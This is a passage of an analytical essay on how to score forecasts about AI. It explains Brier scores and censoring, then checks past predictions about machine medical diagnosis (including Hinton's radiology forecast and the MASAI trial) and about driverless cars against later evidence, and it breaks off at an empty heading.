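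Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities of 100,000 events. Even these forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 settled Metaculus questions, 35 of which had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. He recommends scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed, even if that means discarding known answers.

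This rule works when everyone answers about the same deadline. If experts name their own dates, scoring each forecast only after its date has passed makes late forecasts look better than they are. Suppose one expert says 2025, another says 2045, and the event happens in 2030. An analyst who scores only expired dates in 2031 will count the first forecast, which was five years too early, but leave out the second, which was 15 years too late.

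Early settlement also affects what forecasters say. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a case in which someone who believed 10% would do best by answering 74%. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found substantially inflated forecasts on Metaculus for events that could happen early. Looking back after a breakthrough for the people who predicted it creates a similar incentive. To avoid this, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability stated and checking how often the events in each group happened.

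### Scoring the whole curve

In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. Lehmann points out that nobody can score these forecasts properly until 2038, whereas probabilities for each year would have been scorable from the start. The same is true of AI timelines. If F(t) is the forecast probability that AI will have achieved a task within t years, and y(t) is 1 if it has done so by then, the score at a checkpoint is

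BS(t) = average of [F(t) − y(t)]²

over all tasks whose forecasts are at least t years old. This follows the method that Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, developed for data in which some events haven't happened when observation ends. They prove that the true curve has the best expected score at every checkpoint.

In the example below, expert A's forecast uses the median answers from the speech question, joined by straight lines. Expert B expects much slower progress. AI achieves the task in year 7.

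| Checkpoint | Achieved? | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | No | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.00 |
| 10 years | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 15 years | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 20 years | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |

Over 20 years, A averages 0.09 and B averages 0.39. In year 10, an analyst can use only the first two rows, which give averages of 0.13 and 0.41. The outcome for the later rows is already certain, but using them would bring back the bias towards early dates, because the analyst can't yet score unachieved tasks in those rows. As checkpoints are added closer together, the average approaches the continuous ranked probability score, which is also strictly proper. Extra checkpoints use more of each forecast, but four checkpoints on one task still provide evidence about only one event.

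### What to compare a score with

A Brier score means little without comparison to what an uninformed forecaster would have scored on the same questions. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. The table shows how four simple strategies score on those outcomes.

| Strategy | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities between 0% and 100% | 0.33 on average |
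| "No change": 0% for every task | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 |

The experts' score of 0.21 beats the first three strategies and equals the last. The last strategy requires knowing in advance how many tasks AI would achieve, so matching it is not a bad result, but it is little evidence that the experts could tell which tasks AI would achieve first. Levermore tested that ability directly by shuffling the experts' dates among the tasks, and tested their sense of the overall pace by moving all the dates earlier or later. The real forecasts scored better than every altered version.

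Trend extrapolation is a more demanding comparison. Suppose a system's error rate is 12% and falls by a tenth each year, and the human rate is 5%. Solving 12 × 0.9ᵗ = 5 puts parity about 8.3 years away. The analyst can turn this date into a spread of possible dates by using the errors of similar past extrapolations. An expert who can't beat the resulting forecast has added nothing to the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

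Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are close to coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% for each near coin flip scores about 0.125, where lower is better. Another, who gives 5% for every rare event but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and appears better. For a hospital worried about rare failures, the first forecaster could be far more useful.

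### How many settled questions are enough

Suppose each of a set of unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time and another says 50%. The 50% forecaster always scores 0.25. The 70% forecaster scores 0.09 when an event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, which averages 0.21. Her expected advantage is only 0.04 per question, while her score has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.18.

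After ten questions she is ahead 65% of the time, level 20% of the time and behind 15% of the time. The uncertainty in her average lead shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, n. For the expected lead to be twice that uncertainty,

n = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

With 84 questions, luck would still hide the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 165 questions, and comparing forecasters closer in skill would take many more. In a Metaculus simulation, *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes over 1,000 hard questions. The 2016 survey had 32 tasks, and only seven had a 50% forecast under Levermore's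 rounding.

These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, but AI tasks tend to advance together. Better language models improved translation, essay writing and coding at around the same time, so one lucky guess about language models could make an expert look skilled at all three. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones. The 165 questions then carry as much information as about 9.5 independent ones, and adding more questions can't raise that number above ten. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a single development can't decide every result.

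## Forecasts about medical diagnosis

People have predicted since the 1950s that machines would diagnose patients as well as doctors do, and several of the dates they gave have passed. Few forecasters stated probabilities, so analysts can seldom calculate a Brier score. Readers can still check which of the four thresholds a forecast depended on and whether medicine had crossed it by the predicted date.

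### Formulas that matched clinicians

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person. A clinician can weigh test scores, history and impressions, or a clerk can put the figures into a formula or look them up in a table of past cases. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly he counted, covering outcomes such as success in training, reoffending after parole and recovery from mental illness. The statistical method did about as well as the clinicians, or better, in all but one.

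In 2000, William Grove and colleagues compared formulas with clinicians' judgments across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies and roughly equal in 65, while clinicians were clearly better in eight. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview notes.

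Meehl thought clinicians had one clear advantage over formulas, because they can use rare facts the formula leaves out. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. Such facts are also why an AI that matches clinicians on tests may not match them in practice. The 136 studies suggest, though, that clinicians often think they have found such an exception when they haven't.

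Computers soon gave similar results in hospitals. In 1972 Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds reported on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. Their program calculated the probability of each common cause from the patient's symptoms and was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. Eight British centres then tried the system on 16,737 patients, and by 1986 they had reported a rise in the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses from 45.6% to 65.3%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may account for some of the gain. The program never became a standard part of emergency care. Doctors in some fields, such as cardiology, adopted simple risk scores, but only as aids to their own judgment. A forecast based on Meehl's results that formulas would soon take over diagnosis would have been wrong for decades.

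### Schwartz's thirty-year forecast

In 1970 the physician William Schwartz forecast in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that by 2000 computers would have an entirely new role in medicine, extending and in some cases largely replacing doctors' intellectual powers.

Schwartz checked his own forecast in 1987, when he and the computer scientists Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits wrote in the same journal that few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to physicians. In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues tested four commercial diagnostic programs on 105 difficult cases, and the programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of them. By 2000, doctors used computers mainly for records, test results and searching the literature. The forecast about replacement had clearly failed by then. The forecast about extending the doctor's intellect is too vague to settle, since a literature search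 arguably does that.

### Products that hospitals bought early

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The software marked suspicious areas for radiologists to recheck, which was supposed to reduce missed cancers. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid extra for its use, and by 2012 radiologists were using it on about four in five US screening mammograms.

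Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. In those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance. If the gain was real, it came with roughly 150 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. A larger study by Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015 found no improvement on any measure. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the software's failure partly to its many false marks.

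By 2013, software was helping to read most American mammograms, but it had not made the readings more accurate. A forecaster in 1998 could therefore have been right about the software's adoption and wrong about its accuracy, so use of a system is weak evidence that it matches human judgment.

After IBM's Watson beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it as an adviser to cancer doctors. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that Watson would support its campaign to end cancer. University of Texas auditors later found that MD Anderson had spent $62 million on the project, which it had paused without putting the system into routine use. The auditors reviewed contracts and payments and gave no opinion on whether the software worked.

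Most of the published evidence on a related product, Watson for Oncology, came from studies of how often its advice agreed with that of specialists. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues found that it agreed with a panel of specialists in Bangalore in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. Agreement can show that the software gives the same advice as specialists, but not that patients do better or that the software would be right where the specialists are wrong. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

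### What Hinton forecast in 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made the best-known forecast about medical AI at a conference in Toronto in 2016. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, and said people should stop training new ones.

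Hinton did not define "better", and neither did Musk in his forecast about surgeons. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if he meant that AI would be better at the whole job, and if hospitals were allowed to use AI without a radiologist.

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he now expects a radiologist and AI together to interpret most medical images, more efficiently and more accurately than before. The article, written for radiologists, summarises the 2016 claim as AI doing "all of the things radiologists can do", which is broader than what Hinton said.

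Others made similar forecasts that year. Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and of pathologists who examine tissue. They said algorithms could already replace the second of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in many countries, and would soon be more accurate than people. In another article, Katie Chockley and Emanuel expected machine learning to become a powerful force in radiology within five to ten years, and perhaps to end it as a thriving specialty.

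Doctors were more sceptical, although surveys mostly asked them whether AI would replace them, not whether it would match their judgment. In a study published in 2018, Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 720 British general practitioners, and 68% thought it unlikely that technology would ever fully replace doctors in diagnosing patients. But 80% thought it could take over their paperwork, and most of those expected this within ten years. AI tools that write up consultations have since spread quickly, so the doctors judged that part of their work well. Jane Scheetz and colleagues surveyed 632 eye specialists, skin specialists and radiologists in Australia and New Zealand, and 86% expected AI to affect the need for staff within a decade. Only about 5% of the radiologists they contacted replied, and an "effect" could mean needing either more staff or fewer.

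### Scans: from test sets to a randomised trial

Within three years of Hinton's talk, AI matched the average radiologist in a test of reading mammograms. In 2019 Alejandro Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared one system with 101 radiologists on 2,652 examinations. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without cancer. The system scored 0.840 and the average radiologist 0.814. The system scored higher than 61% of the radiologists, but not higher than the best.

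Later studies support this average but show how unstable it is. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of deep-learning systems reading alone, with over 1.2 million examinations, and found an AUC of 0.890. For a new screening programme, however, their model gives a likely range of 0.731 to 0.960, the bottom of which is well below the average radiologist. Local settings explain some of this variation. In one UK region, the manufacturer's preset threshold led to a recall rate of 48.3%. Staff recalibrated the system and brought this down to 13.0%, but a software upgrade to the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate.

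Ciurescu and colleagues also found no sign that accuracy rose with year of publication, so a forecaster would have had no trend in published accuracy to extrapolate between 2019 and 2025. The quality of the evidence did change over those years.

The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI scored each examination, and most women's mammograms in the AI group went to one radiologist instead of two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

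The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) combines them with the trial's earlier findings on detection and workload.

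| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a news release published by ecancer, credits AI with cutting later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial does not establish that. The interval-cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and they succeeded.

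It is also unclear how much the rise in sensitivity helped patients. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the rates imply that screening found about 74 more cancers in the AI group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some may never have caused harm, and treating those would not have helped the women. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or such overdiagnosis.

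Larger non-randomised studies report similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without in a German study of 463,094 women, and 8.2 with AI and 7.0 without in Denmark's national programme. Radiologists in the German study chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Ciurescu and colleagues give these studies little weight for that reason.

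MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can match two radiologists in ordinary practice. It nearly confirms Obermeyer and Emanuel's example of the second reader. It provides little evidence about AI reading alone, because a radiologist looked at every scan. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort scans, but that none of their 26 studies supports using it as an unsupervised replacement.

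### Doctors and AI on whole cases

Diagnosing a patient is a broader task than reading a scan. Language models have gone from well behind doctors to well ahead of them at diagnosing written cases, but there is much less evidence about how well they diagnose real patients.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* summarises a study, published in *Science* in April 2026, of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. On cases that asked what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 86%, against 34% for physicians with their usual resources. The researchers also took 76 real emergency department cases and asked for a diagnosis at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. Graders who did not know the source of each answer rated the model's diagnosis as exact or very close in 67% to 83% of cases, and the model beat two experienced physicians at each point.

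These were real records, with the gaps and clutter that test cases usually lack. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public for *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to similar wording in the press release. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion from the record, without making real-time decisions or managing a patient. Carneiro's description is more exact, because the study extends test parity to realistic material but does not establish field parity.

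The October 2026 study of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which scored 83% on very hard published cases against 36% for physicians with references, has a different weakness, because every one of those cases involves an unusual disease. Most clinic patients with a headache have nothing serious, and without such patients the study can't measure how often the system would send healthy people for scans and biopsies. The test does resemble a doctor's work in one way, since the system starts with a short summary and has to ask for each finding or test before it learns the result. EconoTimes reports that a version set to limit spending still scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of comparable systems. A planned hospital study at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them separately, could begin to measure how often it orders unnecessary tests. Microsoft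 has not given a start date.

Models also have weaknesses that don't show up in a single score. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested leading models across five parts of clinical reasoning, and HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that they were accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at listing the possibilities beforehand. That list matters most at the start of a case, when a doctor decides which dangerous conditions to rule out. According to Science Media Centre Spain, the researchers concluded that nobody should rely on the models without medical supervision. However, the study measured how far models fall short of a benchmark, and doctors fall short of benchmarks too.

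Hinton's revised forecast and most hospital policy assume that a doctor with AI will do better than either alone. In breast screening, doctors do better with AI than without it, but the results on whole cases are less encouraging. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through six written cases. Half the physicians had access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. They scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely. The doctors either often failed to get the right answer out of the model or didn't believe it when they saw it, and the trial did not measure which.

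Wrong advice from AI can make radiologists much less accurate. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The size of these drops is a poor guide to practice, because real systems are wrong much less often and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

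There is also some evidence that doctors get worse at working unaided after AI is introduced. In four Polish centres, experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI three months afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop. If AI caused it, a forecast that AI will match unaided doctors could come true partly because the doctors got worse, which forecasters did not have in mind.

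### Permission to work without a doctor

Regulators have allowed AI to diagnose alone for a few narrow tasks. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. In the 900-person trial behind that decision, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. In 2022 Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal.

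Each system handles one narrow question, and IDx-DR is for clinics where patients would often get no eye examination otherwise. AI began operating independently there within two years of Hinton's talk, sooner than most doctors would have guessed, but this has not spread to radiology in general. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that in the United States, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a cancer that AI missed.

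Most authorised devices assist a clinician. Stanford HAI counts 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025, of which 1,039 were for radiology. Nearly all were authorised through a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without a new trial. Among devices authorised up to the end of 2024 that had any clinical study behind them, only 2.4% had data from a randomised trial, and the share among all devices must be lower. The devices may still be accurate, but the number authorised doesn't measure field parity, so forecasters are mistaken when they cite it as progress towards parity.

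Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis warning model from the records company Epic before independent researchers had tested it. When they did, on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false, Sánchez reports.

### Radiologists' jobs

Ten years after Hinton's advice, the United States has too few radiologists. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of practicing radiologists had grown by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. A recruitment site for radiologists listed 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

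Demand explains much of this. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more people gained insurance. AI may have added to the total by making scans quicker and cheaper. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and Herpfer argues that time saved on one task goes into the others.

AI could be saving labour despite the rising numbers, since job advertisements don't show how many radiologists hospitals would need to read the same scans without it. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist whose company sells software that drafts part of the report, puts the saving at close to an hour a shift. MASAI's 44% cut in readings would be a larger saving, though only for screening mammograms and only in countries where two radiologists read each one. Savings of this size could slow hiring in a specialty with stable demand, but in American radiology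 growth in demand has offset them.

### Was Hinton wrong?

The evidence up to December 2026 supports the following verdicts.

| Threshold | Reading scans | Diagnosing whole cases |
|---|---|---|
| Test parity | Reached on mammograms by 2019 | Reached on written cases by 2024 |
| Field parity | Shown for one radiologist with AI in a Swedish programme, not for AI alone | Not shown |
| Independent operation | Granted for diabetic eye disease and for normal chest X-rays in Europe | No general licence known |
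| Workforce replacement | No; US numbers have grown | No evidence of it |

In Hinton's defence, his 2016 forecast was about what deep learning could do with images. Three years later, when many radiologists thought this was far off, a system matched the average radiologist at reading mammograms. Within his ten-year limit, a randomised trial showed that AI could take over most of the second readings in a national programme with no detectable loss of safety. Someone who had listened only to the sceptics in 2016 would have been unprepared for both results.

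The case against Hinton is that radiologists look for hundreds of conditions on many kinds of scan, and matching them on mammograms covers only a small part of that work. He also gave five years as the main date and called the outcome obvious. His audience heard a forecast about the whole profession, because he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Nine years later he restricted the claim to image analysis, which makes it easier to defend, but a forecast should be judged by what its listeners could reasonably have taken it to mean.

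Hinton's Brier score depends heavily on which event is used to judge his forecast. He gave no probabilities, but "completely obvious" could hardly mean less than 95% within five years. At 95%, his score is 0.0025 (almost perfect) if the event is AI matching radiologists on mammogram tests, but 0.90 (close to the worst possible) if it is AI alone matching them in ordinary practice.

On the evidence, he was right about the direction and, for some images, about when AI would match human performance on tests, but he was far too confident about everything that had to follow. Obermeyer and Emanuel's forecast about the second reader has held up better because they named the task and the person whose work the algorithm would do. Their broader prediction, that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work, has so far been no more accurate than his.

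Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong on either view of the forecast, because it depended on workforce replacement, the threshold with the least evidence behind it. Training a radiologist takes five or six years, so if American hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the first missing class would have been 2022 or 2023. The country would now be short of four or five years' worth of new radiologists on top of its present vacancies.

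## Forecasts about driving

People have made more dated forecasts about driverless cars than about machine diagnosis, and most of the early dates have passed. Company leaders, engineers and AI researchers began making these forecasts around 2012, when Google was testing prototypes on Californian roads. Their forecasts usually refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the automation levels defined by the engineering body SAE International. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains the levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 4, it does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions, but none exists.

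### Dates from companies and specialists

The table lists prominent forecasts since 2012 and labels each with the closest of the four thresholds, or with "adoption" if the forecast was about how many people would use the cars.

| Forecaster | Date given | What would happen | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google (2012) | 2017 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars | Independent operation | Public service in Phoenix in 2020 |
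| Members of the engineering society IEEE (2012) | 2040 | Up to 75% of cars are autonomous | Adoption | Open |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan (2013) | 2020 | Nissan sells self-driving cars | Independent operation | Missed |
| Automated Vehicles Symposium poll (2014) | 2030 or later, for over half | Specialists would trust a driverless car to take their children to school | Field parity | Some parents do so already |
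| Chris Urmson, Google (2015) | About 2020 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | Independent operation | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla (2015) | 2017 | "Complete autonomy" | Independent operation | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford (2016) | 2021 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels or pedals | Independent operation | Missed; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft (2016) | 2021 | Most Lyft rides are autonomous | Workforce replacement | Missed; under 1% of US ride-hailing in 2024 |
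| AI researchers, ESPAI (2016) | 2027 (median) | Machines drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | Field parity, at lower cost | Open |
| General Motors (2017) | 2019 | Robotaxis in large cities | Independent operation | San Francisco in 2022; closed in 2024 |
| John Krafcik, Waymo (2018) | About 2022 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, able to give a million rides a day | Adoption | About 41,000 rides a day in 2025 |
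| Elon Musk, Tesla (2019) | 2020 | Over a million robotaxis | Adoption | None in 2020 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla (2025) | End of 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | Adoption | Missed |

Every company forecast in the table whose date has passed was too early. Brin came closest. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix three years after his date. Selected Phoenix families had ridden in its cars in 2017 with an employee behind the wheel, so a lenient judge might count his forecast as correct. Zimmer's forecast was much further off, because it required robotaxis to replace most of Lyft's drivers within five years.

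A longer list gives the same result. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has collected twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he reports that eighteen have expired and that none came true, either on time or since. He compiled the list to show how strong the hype was, so it is not a fair sample of everything executives said.

Automated-driving specialists gave later and more accurate dates. Organisers of the 2014 Automated Vehicles Symposium asked attendees when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. According to press accounts, more than half said 2030 at the earliest, a fifth said not until 2040 and about one in ten said never. In September 2026 Waymo opened its service in Nashville to passengers aged 13 to 17 riding without an adult, as it had already done in Phoenix, and it advertises the rides as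 a way to get to school. Some parents therefore reached the specialists' threshold at least four years before most of the specialists expected to. But the question was about the specialists' own trust, so other parents' choices don't strictly settle whether the forecasts were right.

Other expert studies gave ranges too wide to be proved wrong soon. In 2017 Dimitris Milakis and colleagues published scenarios for the Netherlands, built with a group of experts, in which fully automated vehicles come on sale between 2025 and 2045. That range reflects the experts' uncertainty, but it gives a transport ministry little help with a road it has to plan now. Industry forecasts have also moved later. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, industry decision-makers expected automated driving to arrive two or three years later than they had in its 2021 survey, and they expected large-scale robotaxis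 in 2030.

The AI researchers' median forecast for truck driving, 2027, is a year away. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver, but weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. A few trucks on one Texas motorway don't show that machines drive better and more cheaply than people, the standard ESPAI set, although a lenient judge might accept them as evidence that a lab could build a system that does.

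### Rodney Brooks's record as a sceptic

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most, he gave a year before which an event would not happen. The last column below shows when each event happened, counting services whose cars can request help from a remote employee.

| Brooks's prediction | Not before | Outcome, counting assisted services |
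|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Phoenix area, 2020 |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere, even in a limited area | 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

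Brooks doesn't count the assisted services, and he judges that none of these events has happened early. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels" like the one he ruled out before 2032. But Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, both have remote staff whom a car can call when it can't handle a situation. Brooks says people in 2018 understood "self-driving" to mean that nobody gave the car any further instructions. He also says the companies don't publish how often the cars call for help, and that people believe it is every few miles.

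A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports Brooks's view. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that this is safe. They came to more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. Brooks infers that the company had too few people on duty to answer.

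There are good reasons to judge Brooks's record more harshly than he does. In 2018 he wrote "driverless" and did not mention remote advice. A person who advises a car remotely about a traffic light is not driving it, and IIHS classifies Waymo's cars as Level 4. Brooks also wrote that without a clear statement from Waymo one must assume that humans intervene, which means that a company's silence counts in favour of his forecasts. If services with remote assistance count, he was about eight years too pessimistic about San Francisco and a few months too pessimistic about Phoenix, where the first service covered suburbs rather than the city centre.

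The disagreement is largely about which threshold matters. Remote help makes no difference to field parity, because crash records cover the car and its helpers together. Brooks's argument is strongest on workforce replacement, where remote help does matter. A taxi company saves a driver's wage only if one employee can look after many cars, and Waymo also pays people to close doors that passengers leave open.

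"Not before" predictions are also easy to get right. They fail only if something happens too soon, so a forecaster who wrote 2100 beside every item would still be right about most of them. Brooks took more risk, and he says he was slightly too optimistic overall. In 2018 his dates were far more useful than the executives' to anyone deciding whether to train as a taxi driver, but by 2024 someone relying on them in San Francisco would have been badly surprised.

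### Why a safety record takes so long to build

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a perfect driver needs an enormous distance to prove itself. Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash on every mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A statistician who wants 95% confidence asks how large p could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty event. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

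p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 3%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than theirs. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20% would require roughly 96 fatal crashes, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

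In 2016 Google's cars had driven fewer than two million miles by themselves. An executive who promised a car "safer than a human" within two years was therefore promising something that nobody could have confirmed from death rates by the deadline, even if it had been true.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. At that pace, it passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in early July. If there had been no deaths, the rule of three would put its death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the standard comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With one fatal crash, the 3 in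 the formula becomes 4.7 and the upper limit rises to 1.7 per 100 million miles, so deaths alone still can't establish that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

More miles will help, but they need to come from a system that stays roughly the same. Each software update changes the driver, so earlier miles may be weak evidence about the current version. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but every car in a fleet runs the same software. The San Francisco power cut stopped cars all over the city within hours. No one was hurt, but a similarly widespread fault in the braking software could cause more crashes in a day than occurred in the previous 200 million miles.

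### The comparison with human drivers

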